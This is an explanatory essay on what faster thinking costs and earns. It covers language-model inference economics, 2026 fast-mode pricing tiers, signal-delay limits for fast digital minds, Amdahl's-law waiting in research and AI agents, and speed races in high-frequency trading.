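Companies already sell language models at several speeds, though nobody can yet buy a human-like mind that way. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, let customers pay extra for faster answers from the same model. Comparing these prices is useful whether or not the models are minds, because only the speed changes with the price. The companies measure that speed against their own Standard service, not against a human.

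### Why cheap service is slow

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so extra chips cannot work on the tenth token before the ninth exists. For every token, the hardware must also read from memory the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out what this does to speed and cost. For a model that fits on one chip,

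time per token = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one takes up, B the bytes per second that the memory can deliver, C the operations per second that the chip can do, and b the batch, meaning the number of users the chip serves at once. Reading the weights takes p·N/B. The arithmetic takes 2·N·b/C, because each user needs about two operations per weight. The chip does both at once, so the slower one sets the pace.

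Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights of two bytes each. Each second, an H100 chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes and do about 10¹⁵ operations. For each token, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds, so with a single user the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. With 300 users, the chip reads the weights once and uses them for everyone, and each user still gets about 200 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, serving 300 users instead of one cuts the cost per million tokens from $2.70 to less than one cent.

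Sharing doesn't slow the service until there are about 300 users. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so everyone waits longer while the cost per token stays the same. Larger models start to slow down at smaller batch sizes because they need several chips, which have to exchange intermediate results for every user in the batch. Each user also has a cache, a stored record of the conversation so far, which the chips must read for every new token and which other users can't share. For Mistral Large 2, Erdil puts the cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens at 36 gigabytes, compared with 244 gigabytes for the weights. With more than about seven such users, the caches take longer to read than the weights. Reading the caches costs about $6 per million tokens, however many users share the chips.

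A provider can therefore speed up the service by putting fewer users on the same chips, but then fewer users split the bill.

### Erdil's limits on speed

The provider can also spread the model over more chips, so that each chip has less to read and calculate. Erdil's full model has four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth (how much data the chips can exchange per second) and latency (the delay in each exchange, however little data it carries). An earlier calculation by Jacob Steinhardt, which Erdil takes as his starting point, leaves out latency. In that calculation, using eight times as many chips makes the model write four times as fast and only doubles the cost per token, and the provider can repeat this indefinitely.

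Latency limits how much adding chips can speed up a model. In each layer of the model, the chips have to pool their results four times. Each round of pooling takes at least 6.8 microseconds, plus about 4 microseconds to launch the calculation. A model with 80 layers needs 320 rounds, or about 3.5 milliseconds, for each pass through its weights. It therefore can't make 300 passes a second, however little time it spends reading the weights and doing the arithmetic. Pooling also takes longer with more chips, so beyond a certain number, each added chip slows the model down.

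Providers can ease the limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. A rule for rejecting drafted tokens keeps the output statistically the same as if the large model had written everything. Erdil calculates that this would increase the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while raising the cost only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

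The table gives Erdil's results for five models on H100 chips at $2 an hour, with speculative decoding. The "efficient" setup is the one buyers would prefer if they cared about speed the way he assumes. The top speed is the fastest each model can run regardless of cost.

| Model | Efficient speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch | Top speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
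| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | $0.54 | 23 | 197 | 199 |
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 | 122 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 | 106 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 | 215 |

The top speed is only 1.6 to 2 times the efficient speed, and reaching it means giving a whole cluster to one user. For Llama 3 70B, that takes 24 chips costing $48 an hour. At 189 tokens a second, they generate about 680,000 tokens in that hour, at $70 per million, or some 260 times the cost at the efficient speed. Because cost rises very steeply near the limit, a provider could get most of the extra speed for far less by adding a few more users to the cluster.

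To find the efficient setups, Erdil assumes that a token's value to a buyer rises as (tokens per second)^α, and that buyers pick the speed that gives the most value per dollar. At that speed, going 1% faster must cost about α% more per token, since otherwise the buyer would do better at a different speed. Erdil found that an α of about 3 matched the speeds and prices on the market in 2024, though the table uses 4. So on a fixed type of chip, providers were already at speeds where going 1% faster cost about 3% more per token.

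His calculations fit the real market fairly well, given that he didn't tune them to it. They imply that speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size. Google engineers measured three versions of a model called PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. The best times for these were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, respectively, which is close to that rule.

### What faster service costs in 2026

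Anthropic launched a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Fast Mode* (2026), a blog post about the company's documentation, gives the price as $150 per million output tokens for up to 2.5 times the speed, compared with $25 at standard speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page now lists lower prices for the same speedup, $50 for Opus 4.8 and $40 for the newer Opus 5.5. If Opus 4.8 has the same $25 standard price as Opus 4.6, fast mode doubles it. OpenAI's *Fast mode* page offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the Standard price.

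OpenAI also has a faster tier called Ultrafast. In its November price list, OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra at Standard, $100 at Fast and $300 at Ultrafast. The list doesn't give speeds, but GPT-6 Astra reportedly runs up to 6 times as fast at Ultrafast as at Standard when developers use it through the API, the interface that connects the model to their own software. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol offers a larger speedup for the same price multiple, up to 8 times the speed for 6 times the price, according to *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

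These pairs of numbers give a price exponent:

e = ln(price multiple) / ln(speed multiple)

An exponent of 0 would mean that speed adds nothing to the price of a token, and an exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the speed doubles the price.

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Price multiple | Speed multiple (up to) | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | $150 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.96 |
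| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | $50 | 2 (if standard is $25) | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | $40 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | $100 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | $300 | 6 | 6 (reported) | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | $60 | 6 | 8 | 0.86 |

The true exponents are probably somewhat higher, because customers pay the full price multiple even though they only sometimes get the full speed. If a Fast customer gets 2 times the normal speed instead of 2.5 times, e rises from 0.76 to 1.

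The last step up also costs more than the average suggests. Going from Fast to Ultrafast on GPT-6 Astra triples the price for 2.4 times the speed, an exponent of 1.25. On GPT-6.1 Sol, the same step also triples the price but gives 3.2 times the speed, an exponent of 0.94.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November and charges 3 times the Standard price for Ultrafast until 28 February 2027, then 6 times from 1 March. The Astra version costs $40 per million output tokens at Standard, and $120 and then $240 at Ultrafast. If Ultrafast runs 6 to 8 times as fast as Standard, e is between 0.5 and 0.6 now and will be between 0.9 and 1 in March.

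Buyers willing to wait pay less than the Standard price. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests if it has two hours to finish them, and 40% off if it has eight. Its Batch service halves the price. A GPT-6.2 Astra token will therefore cost 12 times as much at Ultrafast in March as it does in a batch. These discounts are weak evidence of what slow thinking costs, though, because OpenAI can spend most of the wait on other people's work and then run the request at full speed.

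### The price of an hour

A token price is a price per thought. If it rises with speed s as sᵉ, the price per hour rises as s^(1+e), because a faster mind has proportionally more thoughts each hour. For Ultrafast, the hourly price rises roughly as the square of speed.

Suppose GPT-6 Astra writes 50 tokens a second at Standard, and reaches the full 2.5 and 6 times that speed at Fast and Ultrafast. An hour of continuous writing then costs:

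| Tier | Tokens per second | Price per million tokens | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | $50 | $9 |
| Fast | 125 | $100 | $45 |
| Ultrafast | 300 | $300 | $324 |

Ultrafast costs 36 times as much per hour as Standard for 6 times the speed, whatever Standard's speed is. On Hanson's proportional curve, where the cost per thought stays the same, it would cost only 6 times as much per hour.

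This doesn't refute Hanson, whose curve applies only below his "top cheap speed." Erdil's latency limit suggests that language models already run close to the maximum speed for their hardware, beyond the flat part of the curve. Extending the square law from 6 times to 1,000 times the speed would be reckless, because the tiers cover a narrow range and no company sells anything close to 1,000 times.

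The flat part of the curve is also more plausible for an emulation than for a language model. Thousands of customers share one set of a language model's weights, and a fast customer pays more largely because they lose some of that sharing. Emulations of different people would have different connections between their neurons, so they would have no common weights to read. Copies of one person could share at first, but less and less as they learned different things. A mind that already has its chips to itself loses no sharing when it speeds up, so its cost per thought can stay flat as it adds chips, until latency becomes the limit. Such a mind would be expensive at every speed, just as a lone user in the Llama 3 8B example pays $2.70 per million tokens instead of less than a cent. But its cost per thought would rise less with speed than a language model's does.

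### Why the price is not the cost

Companies set their own list prices, and several details suggest that these prices don't closely follow the cost of running the chips.

OpenAI's round price multiples suggest that it doesn't set them by hardware cost alone. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, so the two presumably need quite different amounts of hardware, yet for both models Fast costs exactly twice the Standard price and Ultrafast exactly three times. The March increase will double the Ultrafast price on a date set in advance. The cost of running the chips won't suddenly double that day, so either the current price is a promotion or the later one includes a large markup.

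Fast mode on Opus 4.6 also raised the price of input, the text a customer sends in, sixfold, from $5 to $30 per million tokens. Anthropic states that the mode's benefit is faster output, not a shorter wait for the first token. Erdil estimates that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens, because a model can process its input in parallel, which uses the chips much more efficiently. If prices followed costs, the premium on input would probably be smaller.

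Capacity is also scarce. OpenAI warned on its *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* page that capacity was limited and that it would choose customers partly by how well their work suited the service. It also limits how quickly Fast mode customers may increase their traffic, and if they exceed the limit, some of their requests may run at standard speed for the standard price. Park (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Pro 3단계 개편 정리*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, that OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for its $200-a-month plan on 10 September after GPT-6 Astra brought a surge in demand. When demand exceeds what a seller's chips can serve, a high price rations the capacity and can be far above the cost of running the chips.

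Even without a shortage, a seller can gain by charging impatient customers more. A shop with a customer waiting at the checkout values a fast answer more than a researcher who will read the results tomorrow does. With separate tiers, OpenAI can charge the shop $300 without losing the researcher, who pays $25 for the same tokens in a batch. Some of the premium also buys reliability, since OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* page promises steadier speed at peak times as well as higher speed.

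Competition narrows the gap between price and cost. For open models, which any firm can download and serve, Erdil found that providers in 2024 charged less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. OpenAI faces no such competition in serving GPT-6 Astra, although customers can switch to a rival's model. The fall in the price of fast Claude output from $150 to $50 per million tokens could reflect better engineering, more chips or pressure from OpenAI, and the list prices don't show which. The exponents are good evidence of what buyers pay for speed today, but weak evidence of what speed costs to produce. They could be wrong in either direction, because promotions lower them while scarcity and markups raise them.

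### Chips built for speed

Erdil's limits apply to a particular type of hardware, and ordinary progress raises them slowly. He estimates that each new generation of Nvidia's chips increased speed by about 25% at a given cost per token. Adding memory bandwidth alone doesn't remove the delays between chips, so in his simpler model top speed rises only with the cube root of bandwidth.

Groq's chips keep a model's weights in memory on the chip itself, which delivers up to 80 trillion bytes a second, about 24 times as much as Nvidia's H100. If speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, this should make Groq's service about 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 it was 2 to 3 times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia hardware. Each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of them in a chain.

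Cerebras, another chip company, makes one enormous chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Much of the traffic that would otherwise pass between chips can stay on the wafer, which reduces both the delays and the reading time. In August 2026, OpenAI used Cerebras hardware to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its Standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). That is more than three times the highest speed in Erdil's table and over 200 times as fast as people speak, which is around 3 tokens a second, although tokens don't measure thought.

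The technology news site tbreak reported a comparison that Cerebras ran itself. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of a difficult exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and had comparable accuracy. Because the models are different, part of the sevenfold gap may come from how much each one writes before it answers.

Specialised chips shift the whole cost curve. A speed that costs $70 per million tokens on one kind of chip, or is unavailable there at any price, may be routine on another. OpenAI published no price for the August preview, so we can't calculate an exponent for the 14-fold speed-up. But the premium for speed could shrink a good deal once wafer-sized chips are plentiful, even if it looks like a law of computing on today's chips.

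### Speed as a selling point

OpenAI advertised the preview as "turning speed into a competitive advantage." Its examples include finding the cause of a system failure during the outage, analysing market signals while conditions are still changing, and answering shoppers before they abandon their carts. Jane Street, a trading firm, was an early customer, but the employee OpenAI quotes praises the speed for helping developers concentrate and doesn't mention trading.

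This is marketing, and OpenAI gives no figures for what any customer earned from the extra speed, but it shows that the company expects some buyers to pay to be faster than their rivals, as the claim about digital minds predicts. In August, OpenAI chose who could have the fastest service, so those customers had something their competitors couldn't buy. By the end of September, according to Park, anyone could get Ultrafast on GPT-6 Astra with a $500-a-month plan. The early customers therefore had only about seven weeks to make the extra speed pay for itself before rivals could buy it too. OpenAI widened access again in November with GPT-6.2 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

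## Delays that faster thinking does not remove

A customer who pays for a faster model gets the model's own work done sooner, but signals still take as long to travel, tests to run, and people to reply. The faster a mind thinks, the larger the share of its time it spends waiting.

### Signal delay and the size of a community

No signal can travel faster than light. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson used this limit to work out how far apart members of a community could be if their minds ran a million times faster than human minds. He allowed two subjective seconds for a remark to reach someone and the reply to come back. That is two millionths of a second in real time, in which light travels 600 metres, so the two minds can be at most 300 metres apart.

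Henson imagined a sphere 300 metres across, covered with a single layer of minds and sunk in the ocean for cooling. Its area is π × 300², or about 283,000 square metres. Each mind is a 10-centimetre cube, so 100 fit on a square metre and the sphere holds 28 million. At 20 kilowatts each, they draw about 565 gigawatts (Henson's 540 is slightly low), roughly a sixth of the electricity the world generates. Henson is right that a litre of sea water a second through each mind would carry off the heat and warm by about 5°C, but the whole sphere would need more water than the Mississippi carries.

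A tenfold speed-up cuts the diameter to a tenth and the area to a hundredth. The sphere holds 280,000 minds at speed 10 million and 2,800 at speed 100 million.

The geometry is sound, but the population depends on Henson's assumptions about heat. If minds filled half of the sphere's volume and cooling pipes filled the rest, it would hold 7 billion minds, and they would need about 40 times the world's electricity. Twenty kilowatts per mind may also be too low. By the earlier estimate, a mind at this speed would draw about 200 kilowatts on the best possible ordinary chip, and the same flow of water would warm by 48°C.

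The two-second allowance matters just as much. *One-way transmission time* (2003), a standard from the UN's telecommunications agency, recommends that networks keep the delay in each direction below 0.4 seconds, and notes that shorter delays can already disturb a conversation. Hanson wants a stricter limit for virtual meetings, with delays shorter than the participants' reaction time. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would then have to be within 15 kilometres of each other.

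| Longest acceptable round trip (subjective) | Distance at speed 1,000 | Distance at speed 1,000,000 | Minds on the sphere at speed 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (Henson) | 300 km | 300 m | 28 million |
| 0.8 seconds (telephone standard) | 120 km | 120 m | 4.5 million |
| 0.1 seconds (Hanson) | 15 km | 15 m | 71,000 |

These distances are for a signal travelling in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum. Signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower, so each distance is about a third shorter in fibre.

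Henson concluded that a civilisation of fast minds would break up into small, separate communities. Hanson objected in *Henson On Ems* that the ease of conversation has seldom determined the size of cultures or cities. People shared a culture even when news took weeks to arrive, and many separate cultures survive today although anyone can telephone anyone. City size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour.

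The calculations support Hanson on this point. At speed 1,000,000, a message to the far side of the Earth and its reply take 1.5 subjective days (Henson gives three), which is faster than exchanging letters by post. *How Transportation Technologies Shaped Empires*, a newsletter article, argues that ancient empires could reach between two weeks' and a month's travel from their capitals. A message to the far side of the Earth would take that long in subjective time only at speeds of about 20 to 40 million. However, ancient empires sent soldiers and grain along the same roads as their letters. Fast minds can send information at the speed of light, but not physical goods. At speed 1,000,000, a one-day flight with a spare part would last 2,700 subjective years.

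In *Variations*, a later chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that typical mind speeds may slowly fall as em cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. By his 0.1-second standard, everyone in a city 15 kilometres wide can meet comfortably at speed 1,000, but in a city 60 kilometres wide they can do so only at speed 250. This limit applies only to minds that need to talk to the whole city. A mind that deals with a few thousand neighbours can run far faster. Henson also imagined keeping a tenth of the hardware empty so that a mind could move next to the person it wanted to talk to.

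### Waiting for the outside world

Most waits are much longer than the time light takes to cross a city. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the rule for a job that engineers can speed up only in part. If a fraction *f* of a project is waiting that stays fixed, and the rest is thinking at speed *s*, the project gets faster by a factor of

1 / ( f + (1 − f)/s )

However large *s* becomes, this can't exceed 1/f. The table applies the rule to a 100-day project with 10 days of waiting.

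| Speed | Thinking | Waiting | Whole project | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days | 1 |
| 10 | 9 days | 10 days | 19 days | 5.3 |
| 100 | 22 hours | 10 days | 10.9 days | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 hours | 10 days | 10.1 days | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 seconds | 10 days | 10 days | 10 |

The gain reaches half its maximum at speed (1 − f)/f, when thinking and waiting take equally long. In this project, that speed is only 9.

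Laboratory science involves a lot of waiting. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, modelled a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of physical work, including 3 months for biological processes such as cell growth. Doing the mental work 100 times faster makes the project about three times shorter, at 12.2 months, and speeding up thinking further would save almost no more time. The project shrinks to 3.6 months only if robots also do the other nine months of physical work 25 times faster. Seven of the eight senior researchers they consulted thought this 25-fold speedup too optimistic. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that a study of effects after three months can't finish sooner.

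Some delays in research come from queues rather than biology. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Almost all of that time is spent waiting in a queue that fast reviewers could clear, as fast colleagues would for Hanson's uploads. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of waiting, so any estimate of *f* based on today's institutions probably overstates the waiting in a society made up mostly of fast minds.

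Faster thinking does not make cells grow faster or relieve a shortage of equipment. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times faster than a human. The copies would do 900 times as much thinking, but the interviews pointed to computing power for experiments as a likely bottleneck. However, another Forethought report argues that experiments could keep getting faster, because better algorithms have historically made them more efficient.

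A fast mind can also use its extra thinking to choose experiments better, so that it needs fewer of them. If better choices halve the waiting in the 100-day project, the limit rises from 10 times to nearly 20. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion, accepts that choosing experiments well makes up for some of the delay, but argues that the slowest step can still hold back the whole process. This seems right, but nobody knows how many experiments thinking can replace, and the answer surely differs between mathematics and medicine.

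### How long AI agents wait

Today's AI agents give a direct measurement of *f*. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs tests, and reading the results before taking its next step.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. Tools took 59.8% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's answer, so an infinitely fast model would have finished this work only 1.7 times as fast. A model six times as fast, which OpenAI's Ultrafast tier reportedly offers at six times the price per token, would have finished it about 1.5 times as fast.

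Other studies used set tasks. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) timed an agent on three collections of programming tasks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counted the time each agent and its workspace took to start. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) included agents that answer questions by searching documents, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) compared the software that connects models to their tools. *DynAMO* (2026) measured industrial workflows and added an artificial delay of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds to each tool call.

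| Work | Share of time outside the model | Limit on the gain from a faster model |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial workflows (*DynAMO*) | 9% | 11 times |
| Various agents (*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*) | 13–48% | 2.1–7.7 times |
| Programming sessions lasting hours (Yu and colleagues) | 24% | 4.1 times |
| Fixing software bugs (Yu and colleagues) | 35% | 2.9 times |
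| Command-line tasks (Yu and colleagues) | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Programming, with start-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 times |
| Searching documents (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | 62% | 1.6 times |

The share of time spent in tools varies widely around these averages. Among the long programming sessions, tools took 3.6% of the time on one task and 74% on another. In the developers' own work, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls and 85% of tool time, while the median request spent 0.3 seconds in tools. A faster model would therefore speed up most requests by nearly as much as the model itself sped up, but would barely help with the slowest ones.

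Agents wait longer for people than for tools. Zhu and colleagues found that agents spent 92.3% of session time waiting for the user's next message. Some developers left sessions open for days, but even when the researchers capped each gap at an hour, waiting for the user took 64.3% of the time. The model itself took 14.5%, so an instant model would have shortened those sessions by only that share.

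These shares come from models that write around 50 tokens a second. As models speed up, waiting takes a larger share unless the tools speed up too. Some will, because owners can divide a large set of tests among many computers. But extra computers don't speed up a program whose steps must run one after another. If such a program takes 30 seconds, a mind at speed 1,000 waits more than eight subjective hours for it, so Hanson expects ems to give up most such programs.

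### Matching a mind to a body or machine

A person controlling a machine needs to react about as fast as the machine can change. Parts of the human body take a fraction of a second to swing, and people react in about 0.2 seconds. If we reacted much more slowly, we would fall over, and much faster reactions would mostly leave us waiting for our limbs to move. As a rough rule, the useful speed for a controller, as a multiple of human speed, is 0.2 seconds divided by the shortest natural period of whatever it controls.

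A load hanging from a crane on a 10-metre cable takes about 6 seconds to swing back and forth, so by this rule a mind at a thirtieth of human speed could steady it. By the same rule, steadying a small machine part that vibrates once a millisecond would take a mind at 200 times human speed. But the owner may not need a fast mind for this, because simple control programs already react within a millisecond and a slower mind can set their goals.

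Smaller bodies suit faster minds. A limb a thousandth as long as another of the same shape and material vibrates a thousand times faster. Hanson therefore gives an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human a body about a millimetre tall. Gravity would seem a thousand times weaker to it, measured in its own body lengths and subjective seconds, and a light breeze would be a serious problem. It could assemble tiny devices at a pace that felt natural, but it couldn't make a lorry or a human patient respond any sooner.

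Factories also have a natural pace. Hanson estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks, based partly on how long a factory takes to produce its own mass in goods. For an em running at 1,000 times human speed, three weeks is 57 subjective years, so the economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

### Doing other work, or pausing

A reader who commented on Henson's article made a good point about these delays. A mind that runs a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects while it waits, much as Magellan's backers got on with other things during the three years his ships took to sail round the world.

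In the 100-day example, a mind at speed 1,000 thinks for 2.2 hours and waits for ten days. It could fill that wait with the thinking for 111 other projects, and so keep its full speed-up in total output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces this argument to the computer scientist John Gustafson, who pointed out in 1988 that people often use faster machines to do more work in the same time rather than finish the same work sooner.

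But each project still takes just over ten days. The mind also needs enough separate projects to fill its time, and running 112 experiments at once requires 112 sets of equipment. If the projects all share one laboratory, their experiments have to run one after another.

Doing more at once within a single project is harder, because each step usually depends on the result of the last. Yu and colleagues examined 212 long programming runs that averaged 9,315 seconds inside tools. Running tool calls side by side, when the agent requested several at once, saved only 54 seconds. Their own system predicts what the agent will do next, starts that step early in an isolated copy of the workspace, and discards the result if the prediction was wrong. It made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times faster on average but almost doubled the use of graphics processors. A fast mind has hardly any thinking time left to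 save, so it gains little from thinking through possible results in advance. To save much more time, it has to start the next test before the last one finishes.

If there is no other work, the mind can pause. At a constant cost per thought, the $1-an-hour mind from the energy estimates spends $2,160 on its 90 days of thinking at any speed. If it also runs at speed 1,000 throughout the ten-day wait, the total rises to about $242,000, and it lives through 27 subjective years with nothing to do. Pausing avoids those idle years, and it avoids the extra cost if someone else can use the processors in the meantime.

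The owner still pays to store the paused mind's memory. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents in commercial use often sit idle for minutes to hours between steps while their working state stays in memory, and that moving idle state out of memory cut memory use by a factor of 4.6. When a developer takes too long to reply, the service often deletes the working state it stored for the conversation, and the model has to process the whole history again to restart.

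Pausing saves money and multitasking raises output, but neither produces a result sooner. In the ten-day project, doubling the mind's speed from 1,000 to 2,000 would save 65 minutes, while a laboratory that worked 10% faster would save most of a day.

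## Measuring what speed earns in markets

Speed can earn money in two ways. In ordinary production, a faster mind finishes work sooner, and the buyer gains whatever the saved time is worth. In a race, a mind gains only by being ahead of its rivals, but even a tiny lead is enough.

### One fast mind or a hundred copies

Suppose a job takes 100 hours of thinking at human speed. For the same cost per thought, a buyer can hire one mind that runs at 100 times human speed or 100 copies that run at human speed. The fast mind finishes in an hour. The copies can split the independent parts of the job, but one copy has to do the serial steps alone. If the job is 30% serial, those steps take 30 hours and the 100 copies do the other 70 hours of work in 42 minutes, so they finish in 30.7 hours.

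| Serial share of the job | One mind at speed 100 | 100 copies at speed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 10% | 1 hour | 10.9 hours |
| 30% | 1 hour | 30.7 hours |
| 100% | 1 hour | 100 hours |

The copies need not cost more than the fast mind, because 99 of them can pause during the serial steps. At $1 for each hour of human-speed thinking, the job costs about $100 either way. The fast mind saves 29.7 hours, which are often worth very little. If the finished job is worth $10,000 and the interest rate is 5% a year, getting it 29.7 hours later costs the buyer $1.70. Without a deadline, a 2% premium on fast thinking would therefore make the copies the better choice. In an economy that doubles every month, the same delay costs about $280, and the buyer would pay a much larger premium.

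A long queue of jobs narrows the difference. If the buyer has 100 such jobs, each copy can take one, and all 100 finish after 100 hours. The fast mind finishes one job an hour, so it also needs 100 hours to finish them all. The average wait for a job is 50.5 hours with the fast mind instead of 100, but total output is the same.

Copies also lose time to coordination. Briefing them takes little time, because the owner can brief one mind and then copy it, but someone still has to merge their results, which a single fast mind doesn't require. Suppose merging takes five minutes per copy. With 100 copies, the 30% serial job now takes 39 hours. The buyer does best with 29 copies, which finish in 34.8 hours, because each further copy adds more merging time than it saves.

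A buyer who hires 100 minds instead of one fast one can choose different minds rather than copies, and get a range of skills that no single mind has. Fast minds may also wear out sooner. Hanson wondered in Extropy whether an upload might go mad, or lose its ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. At speed 100, a mind reaches 1,000 subjective years in a decade, and its owner might then have to restore an old backup and lose what the mind had learned since.

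### Why faster traders did not use up the prize

Extra copies are nearly useless in a race. A mind at speed 100 would react in about 0.002 seconds, while 100 copies at speed 1 would each take 0.2 seconds, so the faster mind would win every time.

High-frequency trading is the best-measured race for speed. Trading firms use programs that buy and sell within millionths of a second of a price change. These programs aren't digital minds, but they compete directly on speed because an exchange handles orders one at a time, in order of arrival. The exchange also keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, which become outdated when news changes what a share is worth. The traders who posted these offers try to cancel them before others can trade at the old price. Economists call trading on outdated offers latency arbitrage.

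Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares with a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices normally move together, but not from one millisecond to the next. When the futures price jumps, the fund is briefly too cheap or too expensive. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The gaps stayed equally profitable over that period.

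The gaps stayed profitable because their size depends on how far the futures price jumps, which traders' speed hardly affects. Speed determines how long the gap stays open and who gets the money. If every firm halves its reaction time, the gap closes sooner, but the firm that was ahead is still ahead. In an ordinary market, buyers compete for a bargain by offering more until it is no longer a bargain, but here the exchange gives it to the first order at the old price, so rivals compete by arriving earlier. A signal needs about 4 milliseconds to get from Chicago, where the futures trade, to the exchanges around New York, and even if every firm reached that limit, one order would still arrive first.

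Traders who post offers also cannot protect themselves by being as fast as everyone else. Suppose seven firms are equally fast and one of them has posted an offer that is now out of date. That firm sends a cancellation, the other six each send an order to accept the offer, and each message is equally likely to arrive first. The firm that posted the offer loses money six times out of seven, while a slower firm would lose every time.

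### How often traders race, and for how much

Budish and colleagues valued the trade between futures and fund at about $75 million a year, but that is only one trade. Measuring all the races on an exchange is harder because ordinary market data omit the losers' orders, which arrived too late to change anything. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the London Stock Exchange's own log of 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, which included the failed ones. They counted a race when at least two traders sent messages about the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the later message came too soon to be a response to the earlier one.

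Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Margins were so small that in about 4% of races the exchange's own systems let the later message through first. For a typical large share, races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races. The same firms also accounted for a similar percentage of the losses, which fits a contest between a few firms of nearly equal speed.

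An average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in around a fifth of races. Races across the UK were worth about £60 million a year in total, which Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated to about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets. Their range was $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages had to be to count as a race.

### Being fast and being ahead

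If these contests are races, a firm's speed rank should matter more than its absolute speed. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues tested this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), using 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares between 2010 and 2014. They measured how quickly each firm placed a new order after someone traded against one of its standing offers. The fastest firm's time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years.

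The fastest firm earned about 51,000 kronor (roughly $6,500) a day in trading revenue, while firms outside the five fastest earned about 11,000. Once Baron and colleagues took rank into account, a firm's speed in microseconds no longer made a clear difference to its revenue. The fastest firms made more because they reached more of the opportunities, not because they made more per krona traded.

Fast firms might earn more only because they are better run, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. Revenue rose more for the firms that moved up than for those that moved down. This suggests that being faster than rivals increases revenue, though seven firms is a small sample.

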